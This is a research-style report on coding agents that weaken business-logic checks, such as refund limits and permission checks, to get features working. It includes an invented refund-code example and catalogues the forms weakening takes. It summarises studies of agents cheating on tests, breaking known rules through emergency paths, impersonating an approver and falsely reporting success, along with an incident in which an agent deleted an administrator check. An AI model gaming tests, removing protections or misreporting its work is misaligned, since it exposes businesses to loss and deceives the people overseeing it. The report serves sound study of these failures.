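# Coding agents that make a feature work by weakening business-logic checks

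## What does it mean to weaken a business-logic check?

A coding agent is an AI model that reads a code base, edits files, and runs commands and tests to complete a task with little supervision. Developers give these agents features to build and bugs to fix, often in software that handles payments, customer records or access rights. Such software contains checks, which are pieces of code that block actions that break a rule. For example, a shop's program may block a refund larger than the amount the customer paid.

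Weakening a business-logic check means making any change after which an existing check blocks fewer forbidden actions than before. An agent may do this when a check blocks a feature the developer wants, instead of finding out why and fixing the cause. The program still runs and the new feature works, so the loss shows only when somebody attempts a forbidden action and succeeds. The definition ignores motive, because an agent that misread the rule and one that deliberately went around it can leave behind the same code.

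### What a coding agent does in a working session

A session starts with a request in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing tests". *How Claude Code works*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to its coding agent, divides the work that follows into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. To fix failing tests, the agent might run them, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read and edit those files, and run the tests again. A test is a short program that runs one part of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.

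Coding agents work in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's agent, Codex. The surrounding software sends the model a text with the request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the text and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model sends a final message. That message may be a single line reporting success, but Bolin points out that the main product of the session is often the code the agent has written or edited on the developer's machine.

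The model therefore works from its training, the request, the files it has opened and the output of its commands. It has no access to a refund policy that exists only in the finance department's handbook. Even rules the developer typed may not last the whole session. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. It advises developers to keep lasting rules in a separate file that the agent loads in every session.

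How closely a developer supervises a coding agent depends on the settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before each file edit. In auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, the developer doesn't approve each edit, and a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones.

### Business logic: amounts, permissions and invariants

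Business logic is the part of a program that encodes an organisation's own rules, such as who may approve a refund and for how much. The rest of the program stores data, draws screens and moves messages in much the same way at every company. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, describes business logic as the rules, permissions and calculations that an application needs for its use case.

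Some business-logic mistakes don't involve a check. DAPLab, which built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools in 2025, gives the example of a shop that takes 10% off the whole cart when the order exceeds 40 dollars. An agent might instead take 10% off each item that costs more than 40 dollars. A cart with a 50-dollar item and a 30-dollar item would then get a discount of 5 dollars instead of 8. The price is wrong, but the agent hasn't weakened a check, because the program was never supposed to refuse anything.

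This report covers three kinds of check. The first, an amount check, compares a number with a limit. *Business logic vulnerability*, a page from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, gives the example of transactions above $2,000 that no person reviews. The limit is one company's decision, and another company might have chosen $500 or no limit.

A permission check tests whether the person requesting an action is allowed to take it. For example, a customer may open only her own invoices, and a support worker may issue small refunds but needs a manager for large ones.

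An invariant is a statement that must always stay true, such as "total refunds never exceed the amount paid". Invariants often concern several actions together, so each action can look harmless by itself. Some limit how often a thing may happen. MITRE's *CWE-837*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers products that fail to stop a user from repeating an action allowed only once, and it gives voting, making a purchase and requesting a refund as examples. Other invariants require events to happen in a certain order. OWASP lists a violation of this kind, in which goods ship before anyone has verified the payment. One line of code can enforce more than one kind of rule. For example, comparing a refund with the sum paid is an amount check, but it may also enforce the invariant on total refunds.

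### Wrong in any program, or wrong only under this company's rules

The catalogue is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026 and lists 956 weaknesses. Most security tools look for weaknesses that a reader can recognise without knowing who owns the program, such as SQL injection.

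SQL is the language in which programs query databases. According to MITRE's *CWE-89*, SQL injection is possible when a program builds an SQL command from text that a user typed without neutralising the characters that have a special meaning in SQL. The database then treats part of the user's text as an instruction. In MITRE's example, a program looks up the current user's items with a given name. An attacker types a name followed by a quotation mark and a condition that is always true, and the database returns every user's items, which no company wants. In 2008, attackers compromised a large number of web servers using the same string of text, which worked against many different programs.

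Whether a missing refund limit is a defect depends on the shop's rules. As OWASP puts it, "If you don't understand the business, you can't see business logic flaws." Suppose one shop forbids refunds above the purchase price, while its competitor also reimburses return shipping. A refund of 108 euros on a 100-euro order is a defect in the first shop's program and correct behaviour in the competitor's, even if the two programs contain identical code.

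An example in MITRE's *CWE-639* has one of the two sorts of flaw without the other. A program fetches an invoice by its number. The developer has passed the number to the database in the recommended way, which prevents SQL injection, but the code never checks that the invoice belongs to the user asking for it. The screen lists only the user's own invoices, but anyone who sends a different number gets a stranger's invoice. The database command works as written, and the result is wrong because it breaks the rule that invoices are private to the customer.

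The catalogue has an umbrella entry for this whole family, number 840, "Business Logic Errors". MITRE's *CWE Grouping* defines it as weaknesses that commonly let attackers manipulate an application's business logic. According to the entry's terminology note, people generally use the term for issues that require domain knowledge or "business rules" to distinguish from legitimate behaviour. Automatic code analysis may miss these issues, according to the same note, because the operations produce no clear errors in the code. Entry 840 is not itself a weakness, and MITRE prohibits using it to label a real vulnerability. Analysts must look for the underlying mistake, starting with the eight member entries.

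Those members cover the three kinds of check unevenly. Unverified ownership, incorrect assignment of ownership, and the invoice problem all concern permissions. The entry on actions that may happen only once belongs with the invariants, as does MITRE's *CWE-841*, which covers steps that a user can skip or take in the wrong order. One member concerns missing limits, but on the allocation of resources. None of the eight is about a wrong sum of money, although MITRE's note lists numeric computation among the weaknesses that can underlie a business-logic issue.

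MITRE and OWASP also disagree about what counts as a business-logic issue. OWASP limits the term to harmful uses of a program's legitimate flow, which it distinguishes from broken authentication, access control and input validation. MITRE holds that many business-logic issues are instances of those same weaknesses, and records a debate over whether they involve any new concept. The wider usage is more practical for edits by a coding agent, because a permission check and an amount check can block a feature in the same way, and an agent can remove either with the same kind of edit.

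### The refund example

The following case is invented. A customer in the euro area pays 100 euros for an order. At an exchange rate of 1.10 dollars to the euro, the payment is worth 110 dollars. The customer has since moved to the United States and wants the money back in dollars. The shop's rule is that a refund may not exceed what the customer paid. Another part of the program allows only one refund per order, so a limit on each refund also limits the total. This is the code before any change:

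```python
def refund(order, amount, currency):
    if amount > order.paid:
        raise RefundRefused("more than the customer paid")
    pay_out(order.customer, amount, currency)
```

The second line compares 110 dollars with 100 euros as if they were the same currency, so the program rejects a valid refund. A developer opens a ticket, attaches a test, and gives both to a coding agent. The test requests a 110-dollar refund on a 100-euro order and passes only if the refund goes through.

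The cause of the bug is a missing conversion, and the right fix supplies it:

```python
def refund(order, amount, currency):
    value = convert(amount, currency, order.currency)
    if value > order.paid:
        raise RefundRefused("more than the customer paid")
    pay_out(order.customer, amount, currency)
```

Now 110 dollars becomes 100 euros, which does not exceed 100 euros, and the refund goes through. The agent in the example does something else:

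```python
def refund(order, amount, currency):
    if currency == order.currency and amount > order.paid:
        raise RefundRefused("more than the customer paid")
    pay_out(order.customer, amount, currency)
```

The comparison now applies only when the refund and the order are in the same currency. For a dollar refund on a euro order, the first half of the condition is false, so the program skips the comparison and issues the payout. The ticket's test passes, and so does an older test that requests 150 euros on a 100-euro order and expects a refusal. The table shows the outcomes of four requests on the same order.

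| Refund request on the 100-euro order | Code before | Right fix | Agent's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | pays | pays | pays |
| 150 euros | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| 110 dollars | refuses | pays | pays |
| 5,000 dollars | refuses | refuses | pays |

The right fix and the agent's fix differ only in the last row, and neither test includes that request. With the agent's fix, the company now pays a refund of 5,000 dollars, about 4,545 euros, on an order of 100 euros. The old code refused this refund, although it did so through a faulty comparison of 5,000 with 100.

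The old check was also too lax in the opposite direction. If a customer paid 110 dollars for an order, it would have allowed a refund of 110 euros, which is worth 121 dollars. The conversion fixes this problem too. The agent's version makes it worse by allowing a refund in euros of any size on the dollar order.

*OmniCode*, a benchmark for coding agents (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026), defines a bad patch as a plausible but incorrect attempt to resolve an issue, with no obvious syntax errors. An edit like the agent's fits that definition. The researchers used a language model to sort a sample of 100 bad patches by type, and two of the more frequent types describe the refund case well. A "wrong layer" patch changes the place where the symptom appears instead of the source of the problem. In the refund case, the symptom is the refusal and the source is the missing conversion. A "contract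 violation" breaks a guarantee that the code provides to the rest of the program. The benchmark's patches came largely from failed attempts by small models, so the proportions are weak evidence about the agents that companies use today. The benchmark could also recognise these patches as incorrect, whereas the refund patch passes every test the shop has.

### Forms of weakening

The agent in the example added an exception, but the same rule can be weakened in other ways. In the invented snippets below, a minus sign marks a line the agent removes and a plus sign marks a line it adds.

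Deletion is the simplest. The comparison disappears and the payout stays:

```diff
- if amount > order.paid: raise RefundRefused()
  pay_out(order.customer, amount, currency)
```

With a loosened threshold, the check survives and keeps its shape, but the limit moves. Here refunds above 500 euros used to need a manager's approval:

```diff
- if amount > 500 and not manager_approved: raise RefundRefused()
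+ if amount > 5000 and not manager_approved: raise RefundRefused()
```

Adding a zero to a 500-euro limit exempts every refund between 500 and 5,000 euros from the check. Someone who reads only the new line can't tell that 5,000 is wrong, because the correct figure depends on company policy.

An exception path keeps the check for most requests and skips it for some. The currency condition in the refund example belongs here, and so does an exemption for requests that arrive from a particular internal tool:

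```diff
- if amount > order.paid: raise RefundRefused()
+ if source != "support_tool" and amount > order.paid: raise RefundRefused()
```

The damage an exception does depends on who can trigger it. If customers can choose the currency of a refund, any of them can switch off the limit.

An agent can also move the check from the company's server to the user's browser:

```diff
- if amount > order.paid: raise RefundRefused()        # on the server
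+ if (amount > order.paid) showError("Too much");      // in the browser
```

If a refund check moves from the server to the browser, a person who uses the web page as intended still gets an error message for an excessive refund. But the browser runs on the user's own machine, so an attacker can alter a value after the browser has checked it, or remove the check from the page, and send the request anyway. MITRE's *CWE-602* covers servers that rely on the client, meaning the user's side of the connection, for their protection, and recommends repeating every such check on the server. It does not advise against checks in the browser, which give honest users quick feedback. Moving the refund check weakens it only because the server no longer performs it.

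In larger programs a check is often a function of its own, which other code must call. The agent can leave the function untouched and drop the call:

```diff
  def check_refund_limit(order, amount): ...
- check_refund_limit(order, amount)
```

The refund limit function no longer runs when a customer asks for a refund. It is still in the code base, complete and correct, so a search for the limit finds it and tests that call it directly still pass.

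Finally, the agent can keep the call and discard its result. Many checks refuse an action by raising an error, which stops the program from going on to the next step. Code that catches the error and carries on turns the refusal into a remark in a log file:

```python
try: check_refund_limit(order, amount)
except RefundRefused: log.warning("refund over the limit")
```

The closest entry in the catalogue is MITRE's *CWE-636*, which covers products that fall back to a less secure state when they meet an error. Engineers call this "failing open", and MITRE traces it to the wish to keep a product working and hold down support costs. The fit is not exact, because failing open usually concerns a breakdown. For instance, the exchange-rate service might not respond, so the program must either refuse all dollar refunds or allow them all. In the snippet, the error occurs because the check is working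 correctly. This form of weakening resembles a habit that DAPLab observed in its applications, where agents repeatedly suppressed errors and prioritized runnable code over correct code.

### Omission and legitimate removal

An omission is a check that the rules require but nobody wrote. Both of MITRE's code examples on this point are omissions. The invoice program never checks whether the user owns the invoice. In the example for CWE-841, a file server checks that a user has logged in and owns a file before sending it, but lists the contents of any directory to anyone.

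Omitting a check and weakening an existing one can leave a program in the same state. The CWE entries do not separate the two, because they describe a product as it stands: a restriction that it "does not enforce or incorrectly enforces" (CWE-837). Whether the product used to enforce the restriction matters for judging coding agents. An agent that omits a check has failed to supply something that often nobody asked for, whereas an agent that weakens one has undone a working protection that somebody thought necessary. Unlike omission, weakening also leaves evidence, because the new program can be compared with an earlier version that had the stronger check.

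Weakening is harder to distinguish from omission when an agent adds a new route to an existing action. Suppose it builds a page for refunding many orders at once, and the page calls the payout function directly. The original check is intact and still applies to every request that reaches it, but the new page bypasses it. It is reasonable to count this as weakening, because every refund used to have to pass the check and now some don't. If the agent instead built a gift-card feature with no limit on card value, for a shop that had never sold gift cards, the missing limit would be an omission.

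Some edits remove or loosen a check legitimately, without allowing a forbidden action. Companies change their rules, and a check that enforces an abandoned rule is a bug. If the finance department decides that refunds between 500 and 5,000 euros no longer need a manager's approval, raising the threshold from 500 to 5,000 is correct, even though the edit is identical to the one shown above as a weakening. A developer may also delete a check in one file because an equivalent one now runs elsewhere on the server.

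The definition therefore depends heavily on the word "forbidden." The right fix in the refund example makes the program refuse fewer requests, since it now pays the 110 dollars, but the rules never forbade that refund. Counting refusals before and after an edit cannot show whether a check has become weaker. To judge that, someone has to know which refusals the company wanted, and the code may not record this.

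## Why would a coding agent remove a check instead of fixing the cause?

When a check blocks a feature, the agent sees an error. Removing the check stops the error, and the program can then break a business rule without producing one. Fixing the cause also stops the error, but it usually takes more work and more knowledge of the program. This difference in effort doesn't explain why some models take such shortcuts often and others never do.

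Published experiments support four explanations to different degrees. Agents get feedback on code but hardly any on rules, training rewards them for passing tests, they knowingly put the user's goal above a rule, and they copy the code around them. All four can apply to the same edit. Almost none of the experiments involve an existing check in a code base, so most of the evidence on why agents remove checks is indirect.

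### What the agent observes

In the refund example, the agent gets a `RefundRefused` error until it edits the comparison, and then the tests pass. It gets no message about a 5,000-dollar refund, because nobody has requested one.

Let T be the set of tests that the agent can see, where each test pairs a request with its correct outcome. Let F be the program after the right fix, W the program after the weakening, and D the set of requests that F and W treat differently. If no test in T uses a request from D, then F and W pass and fail the same tests, so the agent cannot tell from the test results which of the two it has written. In the refund example, D contains the refunds in a foreign currency that are worth more than the customer paid, and neither of the shop's two tests makes such a request.

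Deleting the check would have failed the older test, which passes only if the program refuses 150 euros. The agent's currency exception passes both tests. If a program's tests cover only requests that should succeed, an agent can delete any check and still pass T.

Deleting the check is also a shorter edit, since the agent only has to cut two lines. To fix the comparison, it has to find the conversion function, work out which currency to convert into, and make sure that rounding doesn't push 110 dollars a fraction above 100 euros. A mistake in any of these steps may fail the ticket's test, whereas a missing check can't block a request that should succeed.

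An agent sees more than test results, though. It has also read the check, which includes the rule in its error message ("more than the customer paid"). It could write its own test for a 5,000-dollar refund. But the weakened program would report a successful payout, and the agent would recognise that as wrong only if it already had the rule in mind.

### Uneven feedback

Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, studied agents in Odoo, an enterprise resource planning system, which is software for a company's sales, stock, purchasing and staff records. The models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The researchers set up a fictional company and wrote 20 scenarios of rising difficulty. The agent got an instruction, a rulebook, and a command line where it could run its own code against the company's data. In one scenario it had to supply 40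 chairs to one customer and 30 to another, within each customer's deadline and budget, while keeping a gross margin of at least 25%. A separate program then compared the database with the correct end state.

On ten easy scenarios, the agent with Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%. Its performance broke down as the number of decisions and constraints grew, and some of the failures had little to do with programming skill. One rule allowed orders only from American vendors. The database had a country field, but the agent wrote a filter that accepted any vendor with "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst" in its name. In a holiday-planning scenario, it ignored a rule that days off must be consecutive. In some purchasing scenarios, it looked up the margin requirement correctly but did not apply it. The agent almost always reported success, even when it had failed.

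Ivanov and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to a difference in feedback. A misspelt field name or a malformed request raises an exception, which the agent reads and corrects. An order from the wrong vendor raises no exception, because Odoo rejects malformed requests but has no record of the rulebook. They add that training may teach models to treat code that runs as a task done well. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the feedback, for example by making Odoo raise an error for each broken rule.

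Suppressing errors, one of nine types of failure that DAPLab identified, fits this pattern. For example, a user of a journal application clicks a button to get a summary, and the request fails on the server. The agent's code catches the error and writes it to a developer log, but the user still sees "Generating…".

Both studies cover rules that an agent ignored or coded wrongly, not checks that it removed. The argument has to change for existing checks, because a check is the one place where breaking a rule does raise an error. But that error looks much like any other. `RefundRefused` and the exception for a misspelt field name both reach the agent as a few lines of output, and both keep the test from passing. The right response to most exceptions is to change the code until they stop. An agent that responds to a refusal in the same way removes its only feedback on the rule, and the refund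 program, like Odoo, then raises no error when the rule is broken.

But uneven feedback can't be the whole explanation. Every agent that works with tests gets it, yet agents built on different models behave very differently under the same tests.

### Training that rewards passing tests

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) explains that developers usually give the model a public code base from before a known bug was fixed, along with the bug report. They reward the model if its edit passes tests that failed before the fix and passed after it. Gui points out that this reward captures only part of the goal, so training reinforces an edit that passes the tests in a way that defeats their purpose just as it reinforces a real solution.

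A simplified model shows how this could favour weakening without anyone intending it. Suppose that the model chooses among a fixed set of edits, that F and W both earn a reward of 1, and that edits which fail the tests earn 0. Write p(F) and p(W) for the probabilities of choosing each, and J for the average reward. Under the basic training rule, known as policy gradient, the logarithm of the ratio p(W)/p(F) then changes at a rate proportional to

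(p(W) − p(F)) × (1 − J).

As long as some attempts still fail, J is below 1 and the second factor is positive. Training then widens the lead of whichever edit the model already chose more often, although both earn the same reward. If the shorter edit is easier to find, training favors it. The effect reverses if the reward tests include a request from D, because W then earns nothing and training favors F.

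Real training is far more complicated, and outsiders rarely see it, but they can measure how often finished models pass tests by illegitimate means. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) did this in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version they changed one expected value, so a test might require a function to report that 7 is not prime. In the "conflicting" version they kept the correct test and added another that contradicted it. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass counts as cheating.

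On tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from large code bases, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote special cases into the program, such as an instruction to return "false" when the input is exactly 7. These special cases resemble the currency exception in the refund example, since both keep the general rule but exempt the request that the test makes. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases on the one-off tasks, so making the tests read-only prevented only some of the cheating.

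Two later studies tested newer models. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicts the specification. *The Memory Trap* studied agents that keep notes between sessions, but it also measured cheating without such notes and used the same categories of cheating as *ImpossibleBench*. The table gives the share of runs in which each model cheated. The tasks and instructions differ between the studies, so only figures from the same study are comparable.

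| Model | Runs with cheating | Study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | Ozer and Nti |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | Ozer and Nti |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | Ozer and Nti |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Ozer and Nti |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | Ozer and Nti |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% of finished runs | *The Memory Trap* (2026) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% of finished runs | *The Memory Trap* |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22% of finished runs | *The Memory Trap* |

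The differences between models are the best evidence that training matters. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, ran the same 20 tasks on 44 model versions released between March 2025 and October 2026, with and without added pressure such as a threat of shutdown. Agents cheated in 64% of the 2,640 runs. The model version explained 44% of the variation in cheating, while the task and the pressure together explained 5%. Within a model family, the odds of cheating fell by about 71% with each later year of release, though one family cheated at high rates in every version. Ozer and colleagues didn't know how developers trained the models, so they can't say what caused the decline.

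In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a similar change between two of its models. On difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI is describing a product it sells, and the evaluation measured overstepping a boundary, not editing a check. The result still fits the view that developers can succeed or fail at training this kind of behaviour out of a model.

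The rates are less informative about how often agents weaken checks, because in these experiments the only honest outcome is to leave a test failing, whereas the refund ticket has a correct solution that passes everything. An agent may well prefer that solution when it can find it. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit again after a failed attempt, cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38% on average. They suggest that agents turn to shortcuts once legitimate attempts have failed. If so, agents should be most likely to remove a check when the cause of a refusal is hard to find.

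### Knowing override

An agent may also understand a rule and break it anyway to finish the job. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built 97 office scenarios in seven fictional organisations, including a payments company and a university. In each, a user hands over a task and leaves. Approvers are away and the agent can't contact anyone, so it must either break a rule to complete the task fully or stop short and report back.

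The researchers put the rule either in an internal document or in the user's request, and ran each task with and without "persistence", which meant telling the agent to see the task through and sending up to six automatic reminders when it stopped early. Averaged over 12 models, the agents broke the rule in the following shares of runs.

| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
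|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Very few of these cases can be explained by the agent missing the rule. Of 1,016 violations of a document rule under persistence, 98.3% came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. Lee and colleagues had another model classify a sample of runs in which the agent broke the rule only under persistence. In 87 of the 98 document-rule violations in that sample, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. Across the sample, the agent cited the user's goal as its justification in 83% of violations.

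The most common route was an exception path, an emergency option that skips the normal approval. In 52 of 178 classified violations, agents took it after the normal path had blocked them. In one run, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had one. The agent, built on the model Gemma 4 12B, tried to sign in the name of an authorised person. When the payment tool rejected this, the agent stopped and reported that the payment was waiting. After the second reminder, it noted that the documents allowed the emergency option only for payments that a bank had returned, used the option anyway, and reported that it had followed the documentation. When the user's request included the same rule, the same model followed it through all six reminders.

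This comes closer to weakening a check than a missing rule does, because the check existed and the agent went around it. In another run, a code change needed approval from a designated owner, and the agent changed the conditions of the check itself. It used an emergency option to appoint an interim owner, choosing a reviewer who had already approved the change. Misusing an emergency option breaks a rule only once, unlike writing an exception into the refund code, which breaks it for every later customer. The results also don't cover proprietary models, since all 12 models tested were open ones, whose files anyone can download. Their violation rates for document rules under persistence ranged from 1.0% to 89.7%.

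Whether an agent follows a rule seems to depend more on where the rule appears than on whether the agent has read it. Columbia DAPLab wrote more broadly that coding agents treat requirements as preferences, not as policies to enforce. This dependence on location is a problem for business logic because the ticket usually describes the feature, while the rule is in a document or in the code.

### Imitation of nearby code

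Agents read a lot of existing code before they write any, and they copy its patterns. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they also copy its flaws. The researchers took 20 places in well-known C and C++ projects where a past version had a memory-safety flaw, typically a missing check that data fits into the space reserved for it. They cut out the code around the flaw and had agents rewrite it from a description that didn't mention the danger. Each task had one version in which similar code elsewhere in the project contained the relevant protection and one in which it didn't.

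Five models produced secure results less often when similar code in the project was insecure, by 35.4 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of secure results fell from 91% to 42%. In a card-reader project, GPT-5.6 Sol read a neighbouring file that solved almost the same problem, and included the check only when that file had one.

The effect was much smaller when agents didn't need the surrounding code. In 96 tasks that involved writing a new web application, the presence of unrelated, finished applications with insecure code lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 points. These tasks are closer to business logic because one of the seven kinds of flaw was incorrect authorisation, where a program lets a user do something without permission. But the flaws that spread most were poorly protected credentials, access to files outside the intended folder, and script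 injection into web pages.

In the experiments, the agents omitted checks rather than weakening existing ones. The researchers removed the protection from the neighbouring code, and the agents then failed to write it in a new place. Imitation matters for weakening mostly because later agents can copy a weakened check. Once a code base exempts the support tool from the refund limit, an agent that builds a chargeback feature may take that exemption as the local convention. Sun and colleagues warn of a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes a template for the next, but they measured only one step of it.

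Text other than code can also change how often a model cheats, even when its training stays the same. In *The Memory Trap*, reading notes from earlier sessions raised the share of finished runs with cheating from 60% to 95% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 22% to 34% for Claude Fable 5.

### Patches that stop the symptom

An agent repairing a security hole is in much the same position as one working on the refund ticket. It gets a demonstration of the problem, and its patch looks successful once the demonstration stops working. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in programs such as Google Chrome and the Linux kernel. They chose vulnerabilities whose official fixes were complex. All three work for 1Password, which sells security software.

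1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0% of 6,080 patches fixed the vulnerability cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed other behaviour, and 53.9% left it open, introduced a new vulnerability, or both. More than a third of the patches that counted as fixes were fragile, because they blocked the route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. In one vulnerability, Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, passed user input to an unsafe expression evaluator. Both models tested often neutralised selected characters in the input, but the correct fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one, which also stops attacks written differently.

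Most of these patches add a check in the wrong place instead of removing one, but some weaken existing checks. 1Password reports patches that replaced an allowlist, which refuses everything not on it, with a denylist, which accepts everything not on it. Inputs that nobody thought of are then accepted instead of refused. An agent can make this change and still block the one attack in the demonstration.

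The percentages may be unreliable. The same two models graded the patches, and according to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), 1Password's paper concedes that the grading missed most of the defects it was meant to catch. 1Password also acknowledges feedback that its test conditions may have held the models back. Work from outside the company does support the pattern. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) has a separate category for patches that pass every automated check without correctly fixing the flaw. It also cites an earlier study in which an agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, correctly patched 33 of 63 vulnerabilities.

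In 1Password's tests, the share of clean patches rose to 31% when agents had carefully vetted information about the cause and the fix, and fell to 15% when the information was wrong. Most patches were defective even with good information, so not knowing the cause was only part of the problem.

### Telling ignorance from disregard

An agent that breaks a rule may not have known the rule, or may have known it and broken it anyway. Telling the agent the rule helps prevent only the first kind of violation.

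An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of why it removed a check. When Sun and colleagues asked three models to review the insecure code they had just written, the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked to explain the code instead, they answered in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 gave an unprompted warning in 11.8% of its insecure results, and GPT-6 Astra gave none. The models could therefore recognise the flaw when asked about bugs, but their answers don't establish that it played any part in their reasoning while they were writing the code.

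The reasoning that a model writes before it acts is more informative. In the runs by Ozer and Nti, the three models that cheated had recognised the conflict between test and specification in 95% of cases, which rules out ignorance of the conflict in those cases. Their final reports clearly disclosed it in 27%. But a lack of incriminating reasoning proves little. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek V4 Pro, describes models that misreport their work after reasoning that shows nothing more suspicious than a plan to summarise what they had done. It leaves open whether those models intend to deceive or have a habit that misleads unintentionally.

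Some of the cheating happens because agents have conflicting instructions and aren't told which to follow. Ozer and Nti added one sentence to their instructions, saying that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it, and changed nothing else. Cheating stopped in all 280 runs across seven models, including one that had previously cheated every time. The agents already had the specification, but the original instructions also told them that a task counts as accepted when all tests pass. Conflicting instructions can't explain all the cheating, because GPT-5 and o3 cheated in more than 85% of the conflicting tasks in one part of *ImpossibleBench* even when the instructions didn't mention passing the tests.

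The same method would work for an existing check. Researchers could give agents the refund ticket in three versions, with the refund rule only in the code, in a policy document as well, or in the ticket itself, and record what each agent read before its first edit. If agents stop removing the check once they have read the policy, they probably removed it before because they didn't know the rule. If they stop only when the ticket contains the rule, they knew it but gave the request priority. If they remove the check even then, they are disregarding the rule.

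Even in the version where the rule appears only in the code, ignorance doesn't fully explain the removal, because an agent that deletes a comparison has normally read it first. The agent may not know whether the company still wants the rule, but it can ask. It would therefore help to give agents an easy way to ask and to count how many use it. Zhong and colleagues tried something similar by letting agents stop and flag a faulty task for a human. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

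## Which documented cases show it happening?

Few published cases show a coding agent removing a check that already existed. The clearest case comes from a security company's test, in which an agent added an administrator check to a function that deletes records, then removed it in the last round of edits. Two user bug reports describe agents disabling or deleting protective code. The better-known incidents mostly involve checks that nobody wrote, and the most expensive one, at the lending service Moonwell, began with a missing multiplication.

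### An administrator check that an agent added and then removed

In Contrast Security's *Too Many Cooks*, the engineer Shane Schisler describes a test with several AI agents. One agent wrote code from a written specification. Six other agents then reviewed the code, each for a different concern, such as security flaws, access control, architecture or fit with the specification. The coding agent revised its work in response, and the cycle repeated for a set number of rounds.

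The coding agent's task was to build an administrative endpoint (a server address that accepts requests from other programs) for deleting database records. Its first draft deleted records for anyone who asked, without verifying who the caller was or whether they were an administrator. After the reviewers pointed this out, the agent's second version required a signed login token, stored a field in each user's data that marks administrators, and checked the caller's role inside the function that deletes records.

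Five of the six reviewers accepted the second version. The sixth compared the product with the specification, under instructions to flag any behaviour not in the specification. The specification didn't include a login, so this reviewer reported the new protection as a high-severity problem. The coding agent received this finding in a flat list with the others, with no guidance on which should take priority, and resolved it by removing the protection. Anyone on the network could then delete records without logging in. Schisler's team traced the removal back to the sixth reviewer's finding.

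The agent deleted a permission check. This counts as weakening only if the rules forbade anonymous deletion, which the specification did not cover. Contrast Security considered the check necessary. Few organisations would want strangers to delete their production data, so it is reasonable to count the case, even though the product reviewer had followed its own instructions correctly.

The agent removed the check to settle an objection. Unlike in the refund example, no test had failed and the check wasn't blocking the feature. Schisler argues that security findings usually call for more code and product findings for less, so an agent that must satisfy both can do so most easily by deleting code. The case doesn't establish that the agent knowingly overrode a security rule. Schisler says many such pipelines keep no memory between rounds, so the agent may no longer have had the finding that led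 it to add the check.

The final version, like the first draft, had no login check. A developer comparing the code from before and after the session would see a new endpoint without the check, which looks like an omission. Only the intermediate version shows that the agent removed it. Some of the missing checks that researchers count as omissions may also have been added and then removed.

Contrast Security sells software for protecting applications, and Schisler reports a single instance, without naming the model or giving the number of runs. The case shows that an agent can weaken business-logic checks to make a feature work, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

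### Two bug reports from users

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) confirmed 547 safety failures that users had reported in the public issue trackers of AI coding tools. In at least two of them, Anthropic's Claude Code disabled or deleted protective code.

In one report, the agent got past failing tests by commenting out security logic, so that the program ignored it. The user complained in the report's title that Claude always prefers the easy way out, even if that means cheating. This is the closest published match to the refund example, because the agent switched off existing protection to get tests to pass. Al Hasan and Biswas use it to illustrate level 3, silent degradation, on their five-point severity scale. They describe the case in one line and don't specify what the logic protected, so it might have been a permission check or something that every program needs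 and that is unrelated to business rules.

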